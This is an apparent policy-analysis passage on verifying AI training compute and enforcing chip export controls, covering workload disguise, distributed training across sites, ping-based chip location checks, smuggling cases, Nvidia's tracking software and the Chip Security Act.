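The rounding that complicates transcript checks appears even in a small sum, where the order of addition can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, a computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gets 0.6000000000000001. If it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1, it gets 0.6. AI training uses less precise formats and adds far more numbers.

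The TEE experiments suggest two reasons why the order of addition might differ between a run and its check. When chips pass updates around a ring, each adds its share to a running total, so the number of chips affects the order. TEE protection can also change which software routines a chip uses. Asad and Grunseid found that it disables one of Nvidia's methods for combining results and disrupts the timing tests that software uses to choose the fastest routine. A neutral cluster may therefore need the same number of chips and the same protection settings as the original, unless the developer fixes the order of addition in advance.

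Both TEE studies measured speed and did not compare the results of repeated runs, so they don't show how much difference a verifier should allow. Too small an allowance would flag honest developers. If an honest segment of training failed the comparison 1% of the time, a verifier who checked 60 segments, as in the earlier transcript example, would have a 45% chance of finding at least one apparent violation (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). A larger allowance would avoid this but make forgery easier, so a verifier needs tests of both honest repeats and deliberate forgeries.

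### Splitting a run across sites

Rules that apply to large clusters, such as the one in the revoked US order, are based on the assumption that a large training run needs such a cluster. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each would together reach about the capacity threshold in that order, but each site would have only a tenth of that capacity. Reuel and colleagues ask how efficiently such sites could train a model together and how anyone would detect it.

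The time spent exchanging updates depends heavily on how often the sites do it. For the earlier 400-billion-parameter model, sending 800 GB of updates over 100 Gbit/s links would take 64 seconds. If each training step takes 15 seconds and the sites stop to exchange updates after every step, their chips would be working only 19% of the time, compared with 96% if they exchange after every 100 steps.

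This arithmetic leaves out how well the model learns. Between exchanges, each site changes its own copy of the model, and the copies drift apart. Combining them may produce a worse model than ordinary training with the same compute. Tests of training across sites therefore have to compare the quality of the finished models as well as how busy the chips were. If the loss in quality is small, a rule based on the size of one cluster will be easy to avoid, and regulators will have to add up compute by owner or by training run.

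Workload classification could help find the parts of a divided training run. Rahman and Tajdari tried four ways of spreading disguised training over several chips and detected at least 99.6% of it, partly because the traffic between chips gave the classifier another signal. But these tests used at most eight chips in one machine, and training that exchanges updates less often would produce less of this traffic.

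Finding the parts of a training run also doesn't show that they belong together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, advises verifiers to assume that many apparently separate cloud customers could be one actor. Connecting those customers would require identity checks and shared records.

### Adversaries with a state's resources

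O'Gara and colleagues think hardware protections may eventually have to withstand attacks by states. The disguise tests involved much weaker opponents. In both studies, the people who built the classifier also invented the disguises, and they changed only the software. A state could also modify the chips, the power supply or the sensors, and keep inspectors away from some sites.

Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%, depending on the method and the model. At the worst of these slowdowns, the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example would need about 94,000 chips instead of 29,000. That is probably too expensive for most companies, but a government with enough chips might accept the expense for a model it considered vital to its security.

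A developer trying to disguise its workload could also practise in private, because Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, and Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and invited others to try to defeat it. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used about 117 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 chips could supply in less than a minute.

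## Evidence from use: chip tracking and export controls

In 2024 Reuel and colleagues wrote that once an AI chip was exported, nobody could know where it was or who owned it. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but the chips were still "straightforward to smuggle". Nvidia has since released software that checks where chips are, and by December 2026 Congress was close to requiring such checks. Finding out who owns or uses a chip has proved harder.

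### Locating a chip by signal delay

The survey suggested timing signals between a chip and trusted servers. A server sends a short message, or ping, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

greatest possible distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

A reply after 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If a customer says its chips are in southern Malaysia and they answer a server in Singapore within 5 ms, they are at most 500 km from it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 ms. A chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed up light. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that slow replies could also raise suspicion because they would leave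 an unusually wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe.

Satellite positioning is more precise but less useful here. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that delay checks have worked in demonstrations on H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that their precision is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to cause an error of that size. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which describes a similar system for locating internet addresses, reports accuracy within 100 km over much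 of the area tested. Either figure is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

Delay checks work only on chips that are switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, but only in those already under investigation, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*.

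### Checking which chip replied

A delay check locates whatever device holds the secret key, so a smuggler who extracted the key could leave it on a cheap device in Malaysia and send the chip to China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A working system would also have to recognise a chip after years of heat and wear, and reject a device built to imitate it.

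The survey mentions two other ways to identify a chip: a number engraved during manufacture, and a circuit whose tiny random flaws make each chip respond differently. Both would be harder to move than a printed label. In one US smuggling case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

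### How chips reach China

Most of the firm figures come from prosecutions, and many are still unproven. Epoch AI reports that the US Department of Justice has accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary that sent the servers on to China. In March 2026 the department announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national over 600 chips worth $170 million. The 600 were probably servers, because the average of about $283,000 each is closer to the price of an eight-chip server than of a single chip.

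The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI makes such estimates by simulation, using evidence of how chips leave legitimate supply chains and how many are for sale in China. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that the result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if half of the smuggling is undetected, and ten times if 90% is.

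Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Regular location checks could reveal a gap like that, but not who controls the company, a question McGuire (2026) raises in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Three weeks later, a newly created Singapore company took over Megaspeed, which then became a certified Nvidia cloud provider within four days. Suppliers could ship to it without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean.

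Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In his written statement, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who was diverting chips. According to McGuire, senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and did not get a number. Huang has therefore confirmed that smuggling happens, but outsiders still have to estimate its scale.

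### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced its optional Fleet Intelligence software in 2025. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

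On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Voltgrid News found that the announcement gave no start date, list of covered chips or penalty for refusing.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a large deployment for this field, where most mechanisms have not got past the prototype stage. But smugglers may have taken more than four times as many chips into China in two years, and Nvidia has not said how many of its chips are in use in total. The signed reports work only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the H100.

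There is little evidence yet of what the software has detected. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had deployed it to detect and prevent smuggling, but his written statement did not mention any diverted chips found with it. Even a clean record so far would be weak evidence, because customers with something to hide probably did not install the software while it was optional. The new requirement will be a better test if Nvidia reports how many chips fail to respond and what investigators find when they look for them.

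### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Companies could be told to use periodic audits at the buyer's site, certifications by the company, pings or some other mechanism, and the Commerce Department would decide which of these to accept.

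Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the two versions and found that the committee had lengthened the deadlines:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Companies must report chips they can't account for | Rule due within 180 days | Rule due within one year |
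| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Exported chips must have the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the first checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones not until December 2030. A June 2026 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2026) kept the one-year deadline for the first checks. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrived. This is a serious weakness, but the Commerce Department could fix it when it writes the rules.

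Congressional leaders plan to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December 2026. Two days later the Act was not yet law, but McGuire expected it to pass by the end of the year.

#### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises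 the interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

Foster's story is second-hand and comes from someone who wants the bill to pass. Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence, because Nvidia could hardly require customers to use a kind of tracking it thought impossible. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend, because a company can build a working location check without knowing whether a smuggler could defeat it by stealing keys or staging a fake data centre.

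CSET made the fullest assessment in September 2026. It judged five approaches by whether their results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation were not secure enough. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on any one assumption about smuggling. But the simulations compared only these two methods, and can't show that either would stop enough smuggling to justify its cost.

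CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) concludes that a tracking system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends using pings to find suspicious chips and inspections to follow up. It also recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, because a company that sells chips has a conflict of interest when it checks where they went. Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet that condition because Nvidia supplies it.

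Other cost estimates are lower but cover less. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) estimates that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. The US Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Neither sum would be a serious obstacle in a trade where a single smuggling case can involve $2.5 billion. Investigating the leads may cost more. If 1% of a million tracked chips did not respond because they were broken, idle or offline, investigators would have 10,000 innocent cases to rule out.

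#### Backdoors

Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against adding tracking features or "potential backdoors" to its chips, according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Act avoids the most contentious mechanisms. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document in favour of the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. The on-chip licences and off-switches in the design studies therefore go well beyond what Congress is considering.

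This answers Nvidia's objection better than China's. A foreign buyer would still have to trust that software reporting to an American company sends only what it should. Publishing the code and letting buyers inspect the traffic would help, but would not satisfy a government that objects to any American oversight of its data centres.

### Deciding which chips to control

Tracking is useful only if the law covers the right chips. The first US rules, issued in October 2022, restricted chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips running at 600 GB/s or more. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The rules covered Nvidia's A100, which performed 312 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, for a score of 4,992, and had links running at exactly 600 GB/s.

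Nvidia then made the A800 for China. It had the same score of 4,992, but its slower links of 400 GB/s made it legal to sell. Exchanging updates between chips would take 50% longer, but if these exchanges had taken up 10% of each training step, the whole step would be only 5% longer. The A800 became a top seller in China, and Reuel and colleagues cite it as a chip that complied with the rules yet was "still capable of performing complex AI tasks".

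The United States closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. It kept the performance score and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that companies couldn't get around the limit by selling more, smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored only 2,368 but had faster memory than the H100. It was poor for training but good for inference (running a finished model), which often depends more on memory speed than on raw calculation. The government later required a licence for the H20 as well.

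By December 2026 the United States was considering sales of the H200, a faster version of the H100, to China case by case. Another measure attached to the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Once again, regulators would have to define "as capable" in numbers, and chip designers could design chips just below the limit. Even a well-chosen per-chip limit wouldn't prevent a developer from combining many weaker chips or training across several sites.

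### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips instead of smuggling them. If it uses a data centre in Malaysia over the internet, every location check will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) described remote access as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. Megaspeed's business partly involved providing such access, since McGuire reports that its main customer commitment came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

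The US Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. According to McGuire, it bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they aren't allowed to buy. It also requires licences for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nvidia says it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide and supports putting them into law.

Enforcing the rule requires information that a ping can't provide. A cloud company has to know who its customer is, who owns that customer, and whether several small customers are really one large one. It can learn some of this from billing records and identity checks. But a Chinese developer could rent chips through a company registered in Singapore, just as a smuggler can buy them through one, and a cloud company that depends on the income has little reason to look closely.
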